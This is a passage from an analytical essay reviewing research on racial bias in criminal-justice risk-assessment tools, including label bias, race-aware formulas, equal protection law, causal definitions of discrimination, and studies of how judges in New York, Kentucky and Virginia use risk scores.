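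If a developer is confident that *ρ* is negative, lowering the scores of people arrested in heavily policed districts would be more accurate than leaving location out. The same reasoning applies when *Z* is race. Adding race to a formula trained on arrests can make it worse at predicting crime, but a developer who knows the size of the bias in arrests could use race to correct for it and improve the predictions.

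### Separate formulas and separate cut-offs

Some scholars want tools to reduce unequal errors by using race openly. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* compares two ways of doing this. A county could use separate formulas that weigh the same facts differently for Black and white defendants, or one formula with a higher cut-off for Black defendants.

The case for separate formulas is that the same fact may be better evidence about one group than about another. The PCRA, for example, gives a point for being unmarried. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest that being unmarried may be weaker evidence about the social ties of Black people, among whom it may be more common. The PCRA's section on social networks did predict any new arrest better for white people. In a later study (2020), they found that giving an algorithm access to race could reduce the imbalance in error rates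 while largely preserving the algorithm's predictive value.

However, the PCRA's total score worked much the same way for both groups, so separate formulas would probably improve its accuracy only slightly. Label bias is a more serious problem. A formula trained only on Black people's arrests will reproduce the effect of any over-policing that raised those arrests, perhaps more closely than a shared formula would.

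Suppose two men, one Black and one white, await sentencing for burglary. Each has two convictions for drug possession, and the rest of his record adds six points to his risk score. The formula for white defendants adds two points per drug conviction, and the formula for Black defendants adds one, to account for heavier drug enforcement against Black people. The white man scores 10, which is high risk, and the Black man scores 8, which is not.

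Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that separate formulas may be lawful where separate cut-offs would not be. In her view, race only determines which other facts count, so its effect on the defendant is remote, and the formula relies on a generalization about evidence rather than about a race. Both points are hard to accept in the burglary example, where race alone determines which man is high risk and the formula works only on the assumption that drug convictions mean something different for Black people as a group.

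*Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* argues that separate cut-offs differ from separate formulas because every white defendant would prefer the cut-off applied to Black defendants, whereas some people in each group would do better under the other group's formula. Separate formulas could also reduce errors for both groups by making predictions more accurate. The article adds that a higher cut-off for Black defendants leaves white defendants no worse off than before, unlike affirmative action, where applicants compete for a fixed number of places. That is true of defendants, but releasing more people with high scores could lead to more victims, many of whom would be Black.

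### Training on white defendants only

Berk and Elzarka proposed using race differently, by training a model only on white defendants and applying it to everyone, so that the tool treats a Black defendant as it would a white one with the same record. They tried this on records of 300,000 people released after a first court hearing in a large city, about two-thirds of them Black. They dropped juvenile arrests and arrests for minor offences, where police have the most discretion.

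In the full data, 7% of white people and 11% of Black people had a new arrest for violence. The table shows the share of each group for whom each version predicted such an arrest.

| Version of the model | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 12% | 12% |
| Trained on white people | 9% | 16% |
| The same, using the square root of Black people's prior arrests | 9% | 21% |
| Trained on white people, with less weight on violent arrests | 3% | 5% |

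The first row is hard to trust. Its published counts imply 10.1% of the white people tested had a new violent arrest, compared with 7.3% in the second row and 7% in the data as a whole. The test included more than 48,000 white people, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The Black and white results in the first row are so alike that the researchers may not have separated the cases by race correctly.

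The last row looks more equal mainly because the model predicts violence for so few people. The gap falls from about six percentage points to under three, but the ratio between the groups rises from 1.6 to 2. In the last row, it identifies only about 9% of the people who had a new violent arrest, compared with 23% of white people and 28% of Black people in the second row.

Training a model on white defendants keeps patterns specific to Black defendants out of the formula, but it leaves the effects of over-policing in the inputs, where they may matter most and where no weighting of the outcome can remove them. If police arrest Black people more readily, four arrests represent less crime for a Black man than for a white man, yet the model scores both records as if they belonged to the white man.

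*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) also addressed this by changing the inputs. It used optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible. With a single input, this means matching ranks. If a Black man has more prior arrests than 80% of Black defendants, his number is replaced with that of a white man at the same rank among white defendants, so six arrests might become four.

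They want the model to give each prediction to the same proportion of Black and white people, and they argue that this benefits Black defendants as a group while white defendants lose nothing. But the method removes the entire difference between the groups' records, whether it came from policing or from conduct. This is the right correction only if none of that difference reflects real offending, or if society should disregard the part that does.

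### What equal protection law allows

Courts applying the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection treat open uses of race very differently from proxies for race. *Beyond Intent*, a 2021 Harvard Law Review note, explains the two ways a defendant can challenge a risk-assessment tool.

If a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a policy closely fitted to it. If a policy does not mention race, a defendant challenging it must prove a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal effects alone are not enough. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), it added that officials must have acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Under this standard, a court would almost certainly find no discriminatory purpose if a developer counted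 drug arrests because they predict rearrest, even if the developer knew that this would raise Black defendants' scores.

The note argues that it makes little sense to look for intent in a formula. It proposes that courts borrow a test from jury selection cases, where a large racial disparity together with a process open to abuse can require the government to justify itself. Courts have not adopted this approach for risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score that took account of the defendant's sex. The court accepted accuracy as a sufficient reason for including sex. *Loomis* was a due process case about sex, so it offers little support for using race.

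Defenders of race-aware tools reply that the law allows some uses of race, particularly to remedy discrimination. Hellman and Berk both wrote before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, and their position is probably harder to defend now.

It may matter legally whether a developer uses race in training or in scoring. Separate formulas, separate cut-offs and matched ranks all require the defendant's race at scoring. A model trained only on white people doesn't require it, nor does a formula that is fitted with race but then assigns every defendant the same value for race. Hellman's argument about remote effects fits these last two methods much better than separate formulas, although a court could still object to the use of race in training.

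Giving drug arrests less weight for everyone, as Zilka and colleagues suggest, would be much easier to defend in court than halving their weight only for Black defendants. But it would also lower the score of a white man with a few drug arrests in a lightly policed suburb, where each arrest probably represents far more crime than it would in a heavily policed area.

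## Race as a recorded category and as a cause

The Broward County sheriff's office listed each defendant as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other, and almost every study of COMPAS relies on those entries. It is not clear how the staff chose them. Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked one of the ProPublica reporters, who did not know either (*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, 2019). Police departments have no common method for recording race. Some ask people their race, some copy it from state records, and in others an officer or clerk decides by looking.

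These methods can give different answers for the same person. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told Hanna and colleagues that one person's race can change between records even within a single jurisdiction. Recorded race also depends on the options available. Broward County treated "Hispanic" as a race, whereas the census of the time asked about Hispanic origin separately. A Black man from a Dominican family could be recorded as both Black and Hispanic on the census, but the sheriff's files allowed only one.

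Most Hispanic people appear as white in police records that have no Hispanic category, such as the arrest statistics that Blumstein used. Suppose a tool gives a high-risk rating to 40% of 1,000 Black defendants, 32% of 500 Hispanic defendants and 20% of 1,000 white defendants. If clerks record all the Hispanic defendants as white, the "white" rate rises to 24%. The Black rate then looks 1.7 times the white rate instead of twice it, and the gap between Hispanic and white defendants disappears from the data. If Hispanic defendants had lower scores than white defendants, the same mistake would make the Black–white gap look larger.

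### How fairness researchers sort people

Researchers also make their own choices about how to categorize race. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that discussed race at the field's main conference between 2018 and 2020. Of these, 24 mentioned race only as an example or a general idea, and 12 used a mathematical symbol for group membership without defining the groups. The remaining 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes, none of which matched the census.

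The most common scheme, in 11 papers, compared Black people with white people. Three papers compared white people with everyone else, and two compared Black people with everyone else. The choice of scheme changes the results. ProPublica's sample of 7,214 people included 1,064 who were neither Black nor white, and its published counts give a different gap in COMPAS's false positive rate under each scheme.

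| Comparison | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.9 |
| Black and everyone else | 44.8% | 22.0% | 2.0 |
| Everyone except white, and white | 37.7% | 23.5% | 1.6 |

Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their categories. Some researchers used whatever categories their data contained, as one team did with the Los Angeles City Attorney's files. Others had algorithms that could handle only two groups, or merged small groups to get more stable statistics. Just three papers explained what they did with multiracial people. One gave them a "mixed" category, one put them under "other" and one left them out.

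One researcher coded all the papers. They come from the conference's first three years, so current practice may be better, but *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) still found little attention to justifying the categories.

Hanna and colleagues propose that researchers recognize that race has several dimensions, explain how they define and measure it, study the social processes that produce racial inequality, and take account of the people most affected by a system. The first proposal is useful here because a man's own racial identity, his appearance to a police officer and the entry in his file can all differ. Most researchers have only the file. His appearance to the officer matters most in a study of traffic stops, but the race he reports may be a better measure in a study of how a tool performs in some group.

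Hanna and colleagues reject a more radical proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to replace racial categories with "race-like" ones that an algorithm would infer from residential segregation. Benthall and Haynes hoped this would address segregation without repeating the state's labels. Hanna and colleagues reply that people would read the new categories as race anyway, and that a measure based on housing may not suit the courts. I would add that police, employers and judges respond to the existing categories, so a study that dropped them could miss the behaviour it was meant to detect.

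### Changing race and nothing else

A claim of discrimination says that race made the difference, and scholars disagree about what that means.

The usual answer compares two cases that are alike except for race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, explain it with a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to file charges. In the standard notation, the effect of race is the average of

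*Y*(Black, *x*) − *Y*(white, *x*)

where *Y* is 1 if the prosecutor files charges and 0 if not, and *x* is everything else in the file. Nobody can change an arrestee's race, so researchers define the effect by what the prosecutor perceives. The same prosecutor can't read the same file for the first time twice, so they compare averages over many files. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), experiments with matched applicants, formal definitions of algorithmic fairness and the US Supreme Court all point to this kind of test.

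Suppose the file states only the arrestee's race and the place of arrest. The place is either Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, or the Upper East Side, a rich and largely white part of Manhattan. These hypothetical figures show how often prosecutors file charges.

| | Upper East Side | Brownsville |
|---|---|---|
| Black arrestee | 40% | 60% |
| White arrestee | 30% | 60% |

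The effect of race with place held fixed is 10 percentage points on the Upper East Side and zero in Brownsville. If half the files come from each place, the average effect is 5 points.

This test is too easy for many risk-assessment tools because they do not use race. For example, changing only the race recorded in someone's file cannot change their Public Safety Assessment score. A related standard, counterfactual fairness, requires a prediction to stay the same in an imagined world where the person belongs to another racial group. The result depends on what else differs in that world. If a Black defendant had been white from birth, he might have grown up somewhere with fewer police patrols and have a shorter record, so his score could well be different.

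### Whether record and neighbourhood are part of race

In 2016 the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. Even if a researcher cannot change someone's race, they can change one element and leave the others alone. In the prosecutor example, moving the arrest from the Upper East Side to Brownsville raises the charging rate by 20 points for Black arrestees and 30 for white arrestees. This approach is clearly useful for policy because it can identify what the prosecutor is responding to. But it lets researchers estimate only the effects of the separate elements, not the effect of race as a whole.

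The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that searching for an isolated effect of race is a mistake. In this view, calling an action discriminatory both describes it and judges it wrong, and no causal comparison can supply that judgement. The judgement requires an account of the social practices that make up a racial category, and a moral theory of fair treatment given what the category is.

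Her later work with the philosopher Lily Hu applies this to perception. They cite research showing that people who read a typically Black name also form beliefs about the person's class and criminal record. In another study, people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. People were also more likely to classify a face as white when the person wore high-status clothes.

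Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the problem with an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman waving a stick and muttering, with or without a pointed hat. When the woman wears the hat, people see a witch casting a spell rather than a woman talking to herself. Because the hat changes what they think is happening, it does more than add the belief "she is a witch" to an otherwise identical scene.

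Holding the place of arrest fixed has a similar effect. In Brownsville, prosecutors expect an arrestee to be Black, so a white arrestee stands out. If race in New York partly consists of where people live and whom police arrest there, then comparing a Black man and a white man arrested in the same place removes some of what the researcher wanted to study.

Researchers must then either assume that perceiving someone's race brings no beliefs about his class or criminal record, which is implausible, or accept that it does and adjust for those beliefs anyway. If they adjust, they need to explain why it is acceptable for a prosecutor to act on those beliefs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think tests of discrimination are still possible, but they want researchers to state the moral view behind their choice of controls.

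That demand is reasonable, and it applies to risk scores. A researcher who compares Black and white defendants with the same number of prior arrests is treating those arrests as a fair reason for different scores, whether or not the researcher says so.

### Effects without holding all else equal

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, accepts much of this account of race but rejects the conclusion that causal methods cannot handle it. He argues that an effect of race can be defined without holding everything else equal, and that both sides wrongly assume otherwise. For example, the difference between a prosecutor's response to a Black man arrested in Brownsville and the response to a white man arrested on the Upper East Side is still a causal effect on the prosecutor.

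The opposite pairing is also coherent. A white man arrested in Brownsville may be unusual, but he is still white, because people assign race mainly by actual or presumed descent. Researchers can therefore combine either race with either place and define a family of effects.

At one end of the family is the all-else-equal effect, which gives both races the same mix of places. At the other is what Leavitt calls the all-else-within-race effect, which gives each race its own mix. Suppose 80% of Black arrests take place in Brownsville and 80% of white arrests on the Upper East Side. The average charging rates are then

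Black: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

White: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

The within-race effect is 20 points, four times the all-else-equal effect of 5, although both use the same four charging rates.

An experiment that assigns files to prosecutors at random can estimate either one. Every prosecutor must have the same chance of getting each kind of file. If prosecutors in heavily policed boroughs saw more files on Black arrestees and were also quicker to charge, the results would mix the effect of the file with differences between prosecutors. Black arrestees don't have to be equally common in both places, because the researcher can estimate the four rates first and weight them afterwards.

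If the file gives only a name, such as DeShawn or Connor, the researcher has less control, because the name may change what the prosecutor assumes about neighbourhood and record as well as race. Leavitt shows that one can still estimate an effect among prosecutors whose perception of race depends on the name. Suppose the name changes perceived race for 80% of prosecutors and raises the overall charging rate by 4 percentage points. The effect among that 80% is 5 points (4 divided by 0.8), provided the name does not affect charging decisions by the other 20%. The 5 points include the effect of any assumptions about neighbourhood and record that came with the name.

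Leavitt tested the framework on an experiment in which Hispanic voters rated a political candidate called either Josh Martin or Josué Martínez. When the candidate spoke some Spanish with an American accent, both versions scored 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a native accent, Martin scored 0.63 and Martínez 0.62. Voters therefore showed no preference for the Hispanic candidate when the accent was the same. But among real candidates for Congress who advertised in Spanish, 96% of the Anglo candidates had an American accent and 83% of the Hispanic candidates had a native one. When the experiment's ratings are weighted by these percentages, the Hispanic candidate's average rating is 0.10 higher.

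An effect of race can be defined mathematically without holding all else equal, but the definition doesn't settle the moral question Kohler-Hausmann raised. If prosecutors paid no attention to race but charged 60% of arrestees from Brownsville and 30% from the Upper East Side, the all-else-equal effect would be zero and the within-race effect would still be 18 points. Whether those 18 points are discrimination depends on why prosecutors treat the two places differently. They might have stronger evidence in the Brownsville cases, or they might expect less resistance from poorer defendants.

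Leavitt does not try to settle this, but he offers a useful compromise called a mixed effect, which holds some features fixed and lets others vary with race. Health care research already does this by comparing Black and white patients who have the same medical needs but may have different incomes. For the prosecutor, researchers could hold the alleged offence and the strength of the evidence fixed and let the neighbourhood vary. They would still need a moral defence of which features they fixed, but readers could see the choice. Applying the framework to court records also requires further assumptions, because nobody assigned the files at random.

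### Direct and systemic discrimination

The economists J. Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas developed a related measure in *Systemic Discrimination* (2022). They compare the treatment of people from different groups who are equally qualified for a decision, and call the whole difference total discrimination. One part, direct discrimination, is the difference in treatment between people whose files are the same apart from race. The other part, systemic discrimination, comes from differences in the files of equally qualified people.

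A hypothetical tool gives 2 points for a prior conviction and 1 point if an interviewer thinks the person has a bad attitude. It is used to score Black and white defendants who have committed the same crimes and give the same answers in the interview. Because Black defendants are policed more heavily, 60% of them have a prior conviction, compared with 30% of the white defendants. The interviewer also judges 40% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white defendants to have a bad attitude.

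| | Black | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points for conviction | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 (systemic) |
| Average points for attitude | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 (direct) |
| Average score | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 (total) |

Replacing the interviewer with an automatic rule would remove the part of the gap due to direct discrimination and leave the other three-quarters. The Public Safety Assessment is in roughly this situation, and any discrimination in the score itself must be systemic. The simulation by Zilka and colleagues, which matched people on their estimated past crimes, can be read as an attempt to measure this systemic discrimination.

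The measure depends on knowing who is equally qualified. If a researcher judges qualification by rearrest, over-policed people will look less qualified than they are, and the total will leave out part of the systemic discrimination. The researcher also has to choose whether to define qualification by past conduct or future risk, and a gap that counts as discrimination under one definition may not under the other.

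### Rearrest within the same risk category

Two recent studies reanalyze the COMPAS data using causal methods. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Jessy Xinyi Han, Kristjan Greenewald and Devavrat Shah use ProPublica's records of roughly 10,000 defendants to ask whether the risk category accounts for racial differences in how soon people are rearrested.

They used survival analysis, which studies the time until an event and can include people whose follow-up ends early. Within each risk category, they tracked who was rearrested and when. Suppose 300 Black and 500 white people in the low-risk category are still free and have not been rearrested, and police arrest eight of them in the next week. If race made no difference, we would expect three of the eight to be Black. If five are, the difference is two. The test adds up these differences over the follow-up period.

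To judge whether the total could be due to chance, they shuffled the race labels among people in the same risk category and recalculated the total, repeating this many times. They also corrected for checking many follow-up times, since a difference might appear at one of them by chance.

They found no significant racial difference in any category over short periods. In the low-risk category, a difference became detectable after about nine months. It remained when they compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale, when they altered the scores in a way that should have weakened it, and when they counted a return to custody for breaking supervision rules as a separate outcome. In ProPublica's simpler counts, Black defendants had the higher rearrest rate among those labelled low risk, which suggests the direction of the difference.

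The result seems solid as a statement about arrests. It also implies that a study with six months of follow-up and one with two years could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

The gap was detected at nine months, but it may have started much earlier. If Black people in the low-risk category were 20% more likely to be arrested from the first week, a test could easily miss this until there had been enough arrests. There may also have been differences in the other categories that were not detected.

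The cause is also uncertain. Han, Greenewald and Shah suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may build up over time. They assume that, given a person's circumstances and risk category, race itself does not make anyone reoffend sooner. That is a sensible assumption about behaviour, but the data record arrests. The same gap would appear if officers stopped Black people more readily for the same behaviour. The study can show that something beyond the risk category matters, but it cannot separate the effects of housing from those of policing.

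### A 12 to 19 percent effect of race

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make the stronger claim that race causes the average Black person's COMPAS score to be 12% to 19% higher than that of otherwise similar people.

The study used three methods to compare the scores of similar Black and non-Black people. The first gives extra weight to people whose traits are rare in their group, so that the two groups have a similar mix of ages and other traits. The second pairs similar people from the two groups and discards those without a match. The third, called a causal forest, repeatedly divides the data into small groups of similar people and compares scores within them. All three can adjust only for traits recorded in the data.

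The comparison controls for fewer facts than the article suggests. According to the main text, it controls for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. The appendix lists age, sex, marital status, language and legal status among the variables, but not prior record, income or address.

COMPAS does not use race as an input. Two people with identical answers get identical scores, so a comparison that held every input fixed would find no effect of race. The reported effect must come from inputs that the researchers did not hold fixed, and prior record is the obvious candidate. If each prior arrest added 0.1 points to the score, and Black defendants had on average 1.5 more prior arrests than white defendants of the same age and sex, their scores would be 0.15 points higher on average.

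Such a gap could still reflect racism if over-policing produced the extra arrests, but we cannot tell from the estimate how many it produced. The estimate measures neither direct discrimination, because the files differ, nor total discrimination, because the researchers did not compare people with the same conduct.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. The appendix gives estimates from 0.124 to 0.190 without units, and the text treats them as percentages. The published standard errors are about the size expected if the estimates were points on COMPAS's ten-point scale. In that case the gap is less than a fifth of a point, or 3% to 5% of the average score. The true gap may be larger, because the list of variables includes a recommended supervision level, which probably depends on the scores themselves. Adjusting for it would hide part of the gap.

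Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe the same figures in two ways. They first call them a gap in risk scores, which is what the analysis measured. Later they define them as a gap between the recidivism rates of similar Black and white people, and compare them with an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention from another study. They take the similarity as a strong sign that biased arrests explain the COMPAS result. But risk scores, rearrest rates and detention rates are different things, and similar percentages are not evidence of a common cause.

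They also report that ordinary AI models make the bias worse. They trained a model to reproduce COMPAS's high and low labels, and found a wider racial gap in its predictions than in the labels. The gap can widen without any new prejudice. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another have a high label. A model given only each person's group is most accurate if it labels everyone in the first group high and everyone in the second low. The finding is a good reason to be careful about turning probabilities into yes-or-no labels. It does not show that COMPAS exaggerates the bias in arrests, because the model was trained to reproduce COMPAS's own labels.

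### What the fairness constraints cost

In the same article, the researchers argue from label bias that fairness constraints need not make predictions of crime worse. The appendix allows a more direct check, using 1,244 people whose later arrests they knew. They tried demographic parity, which requires the model to label the same share of each group low risk, and equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. The article is inconsistent about whether a "positive" prediction means high or low risk, but the counts match the known rearrest rates only if it means low risk. On that reading, the counts give these results.

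| Model | Black people labelled low risk | Others labelled low risk | Correct for Black people | Correct for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.9% | 86.8% | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| With demographic parity | 97.7% | 98.6% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary model, second test | 52.3% | 78.3% | 74.6% | 78.5% |
| Aiming at equalized odds | 74.9% | 89.9% | 74.2% | 77.5% |

The model with demographic parity treats the groups alike by labelling almost everyone low risk. It identified only 12 of the 262 Black people who had a new arrest, and 8 of the 179 other people who had one. A court could get nearly the same result by not using the tool, which may be a defensible policy but doesn't make the predictions more accurate. Bias in the arrest data would have to be enormous for these predictions to be an improvement.

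The last row supports their argument much better. Overall accuracy barely fell, even when measured by rearrest, and the number of Black people wrongly labelled high risk dropped from 96 to 27. But the model missed 133 Black people who had a new arrest, up from 62, and 128 others, up from 89. The error rates also remained unequal. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a missed arrest, and on how many of the missed arrests were for something a judge would detain a person to prevent.

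## From scores to decisions about detention and sentence

A risk score affects a defendant only when someone acts on it. At a bail hearing, the judge sees the score along with the charge, the record and the defendant, and can usually ignore the accompanying recommendation. The racial gap in scores can therefore grow while the racial gap in who is jailed shrinks, or the reverse. To measure a tool's effect on that second gap, researchers have to compare decisions made with the tool to those made by judges without it, who may have biases of their own.

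Suppose judges in a county with no risk-assessment tool jail 40 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants. The county could adopt one of two tools.

| | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool: jailed | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Tool A: high risk | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Tool A: jailed | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Tool B: high risk | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tool B: jailed | 44 | 27 | 17 |

Tool A gives more Black than white defendants a high score, but judges follow it exactly, so the gap between the numbers of Black and white defendants jailed narrows from 10 to 6. Tool B looks better on scores alone because it rates the same share of each group as high risk, but judges follow it selectively. They jail all 30 high-risk Black defendants and only 20 of the high-risk white ones, along with 14 low-risk Black defendants and 7 low-risk white ones. As a result, the gap in the numbers jailed grows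 to 17.

A risk-assessment tool could widen or narrow the racial gap in detention and sentencing. Black defendants tend to get higher scores, which should widen it. But a judge who knows little about a defendant may use race to guess their risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites research in which employers hired fewer Black applicants when they could not see criminal records. A score could reduce that kind of guessing in court.

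Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, describe an Indiana pretrial tool that showed signs of predicting differently for Black and white defendants. Courts that adopted it nevertheless released more people of both races without money bail, and the racial gap in release did not widen.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Comparing judges with a tool is hard because researchers don't know what jailed defendants would have done if released. They can observe this behavior only in defendants who went free, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem.

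Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. Judges release 70 of them, and police arrest 14 of the 70 again, or 20%. The simplest way to estimate the total for all 100 is to assume that 20% of the 30 jailed defendants would also have been arrested if released, which gives 20 arrests. But judges may have jailed some of the 30 for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If half of the 30 would have been arrested, the total is 29. It could be as low as 14, if none would have been, or as high as 44, if all would have been.

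*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that methods can be badly wrong if they ignore unobserved traits that affect both the judge's decision and the defendant's later conduct. It adds such a trait to the model so that researchers can check how strong its effects would have to be to change their conclusions.

Missing outcomes are a particular problem for racial comparisons because judges jail a larger share of one group. In New York City between 2008 and 2013, about 23% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants stayed in jail before trial. If judges had released everyone, the share who missed court or were arrested again could have been from 20% to 44% for white defendants and from 23% to 54% for Black defendants. Because these ranges overlap, the records alone can't establish which group was riskier.

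### Measuring discrimination by New York judges

Those ranges come from *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), which also presents a way to narrow them. The study covers 595,186 cases before 268 judges. New York judges rotate through courtrooms and shifts, so the assignment of judges is close to random among people who appear in the same courtroom on the same shift, weekday and month. Some judges are much more lenient than others.

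If a judge released everybody, the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among her defendants would be a good estimate for defendants in general, because her defendants are close to a random sample and researchers could observe how all of them behave. No judge does this, but researchers can extrapolate from the lenient ones. Suppose three judges release 60%, 75% and 90% of their Black defendants, and the misconduct rates among the people they release are 30%, 33% and 36%. The misconduct rate rises 3 points for every 15-point increase in the release rate, so it would be about 38% for a judge who released everyone.

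Arnold and colleagues did this separately for each race. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or have a new arrest if judges released everyone. If *μ* is this share for one group, then

release rate of people who would commit misconduct = (share of the group released who commit it) / *μ*

release rate of people who would not = (share of the group released who do not) / (1 − *μ*)

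The study's citywide averages give the following results.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released and then committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Would commit misconduct if everyone were released (*μ*) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate of people who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% |
| Release rate of people who would not | 86% | 82% |

In the last two rows, judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. Weighting the two gaps by how common each kind of defendant is gives an average of about 4.7 percentage points, out of a total release gap of 7.2 points. After Arnold and colleagues adjusted for court and time, these figures fell to 4.2 and 6.8, so about 62% of the racial gap in release remained among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This was their most cautious estimate, and two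 other ways of extrapolating gave 79%.

They call this disparate impact. Like the total discrimination that Bohren, Hull and Imas measure, it covers both direct and systemic discrimination. When they also adjusted for criminal record and charge, the 4.2-point gap shrank by 17%. They prefer the unadjusted figure because discrimination may affect release decisions partly through longer criminal records. About 87% of the judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the gap was smaller among lenient and newly appointed judges.

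The result does not depend very much on the extrapolation. If the white estimate is right, 51.6% of Black defendants would have to be likely to commit misconduct for the gap to vanish, well above the estimated 43.6%. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2026) reanalysed the same judges with weaker assumptions and found a moderately wider range of possible values that still excluded zero.

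Label bias is harder to deal with. Arnold and colleagues measure misconduct partly by arrests and say they take any over-policing as given, so the true gap may be larger than 4.2 points. New York judges also typically received a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist from a local non-profit, so the estimate does not quite describe judges deciding without a tool.

### Kentucky

Simulations have suggested that algorithms could do much better than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which replacing the judge with an algorithm cut either crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%, and also reduced racial disparities. But real judges keep the final say, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, stress that a tool's effects depend crucially on how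 judges use it.

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after, using about 1.03 million cases from 2009 to 2016, and Alex Albright did the same with 383,080 cases from 2009 to 2013. According to Lawson and colleagues' summary, both found that judges released more Black and white defendants without money bail once they had the scores, but that the increase was larger for white defendants, which widened the gap between the two groups.

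Stevenson traced the gap to differences between regions. A hypothetical state with two counties shows how this can happen. The rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and the urban county has 500 of each. At first, every judge releases half of each group. After the state adopts a tool, rural judges follow it and release 70% of each group, while urban judges ignore it. Statewide, the release rate rises to 63% for white defendants but only to 53% for Black defendants, although no judge treats the two races differently.

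Albright emphasized the judges' departures from the tool's recommendations. If the gap instead comes from regional differences in how much judges use the tool, Kentucky could narrow it by getting city judges to use the tool as much as rural ones. Wider use alone would not help if judges depart from the tool more often for Black defendants. As with any before-and-after comparison, neither study can fully separate the tool's effects from those of other changes in Kentucky's courts at the same time.

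### Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing statewide in July 2002. Legislators wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The tool covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise have recommended jail or prison. If someone's score was low enough, a ticked box on the front page of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment such as probation.

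Stevenson and Doleac found that white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get the low-risk label than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the racial gap in scores.

People just above and just below the cut-off should be alike in most other ways, so comparing them can show whether judges responded to the tool's recommendation. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer. So judges did respond, even though they followed only 44% of the recommendations for an alternative punishment.

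Overall, however, judges locked up nonviolent offenders as often as before. They were more lenient with people who had low scores but seem to have been harsher with everyone else. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this change reduced reoffending. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

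To estimate the tool's effect on the racial gap in imprisonment, they used triple differences. Suppose Black defendants covered by the tool were 5 percentage points more likely than white ones to go to prison before 2002, and 8 points more likely afterwards. The gap grew by 3 points, but the tool may not be the reason. If the gap also grew by 2 points among people convicted of offences that the tool did not cover, they would attribute only the remaining 1 point to the tool.

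The actual estimate was close to zero, with no detectable change in racial disparities across the state despite the unequal scores, probably because judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly without the tool. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the data cannot rule out that the tool lengthened Black defendants' sentences by up to about 12% relative to white defendants'.

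In the courts where judges responded most to the low-risk label, however, the racial gap grew after the tool was introduced. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were also more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. But Stevenson and Doleac selected these courts based on how judges behaved once they had the tool, so the courts may differ from others in ways that also affect disparities.

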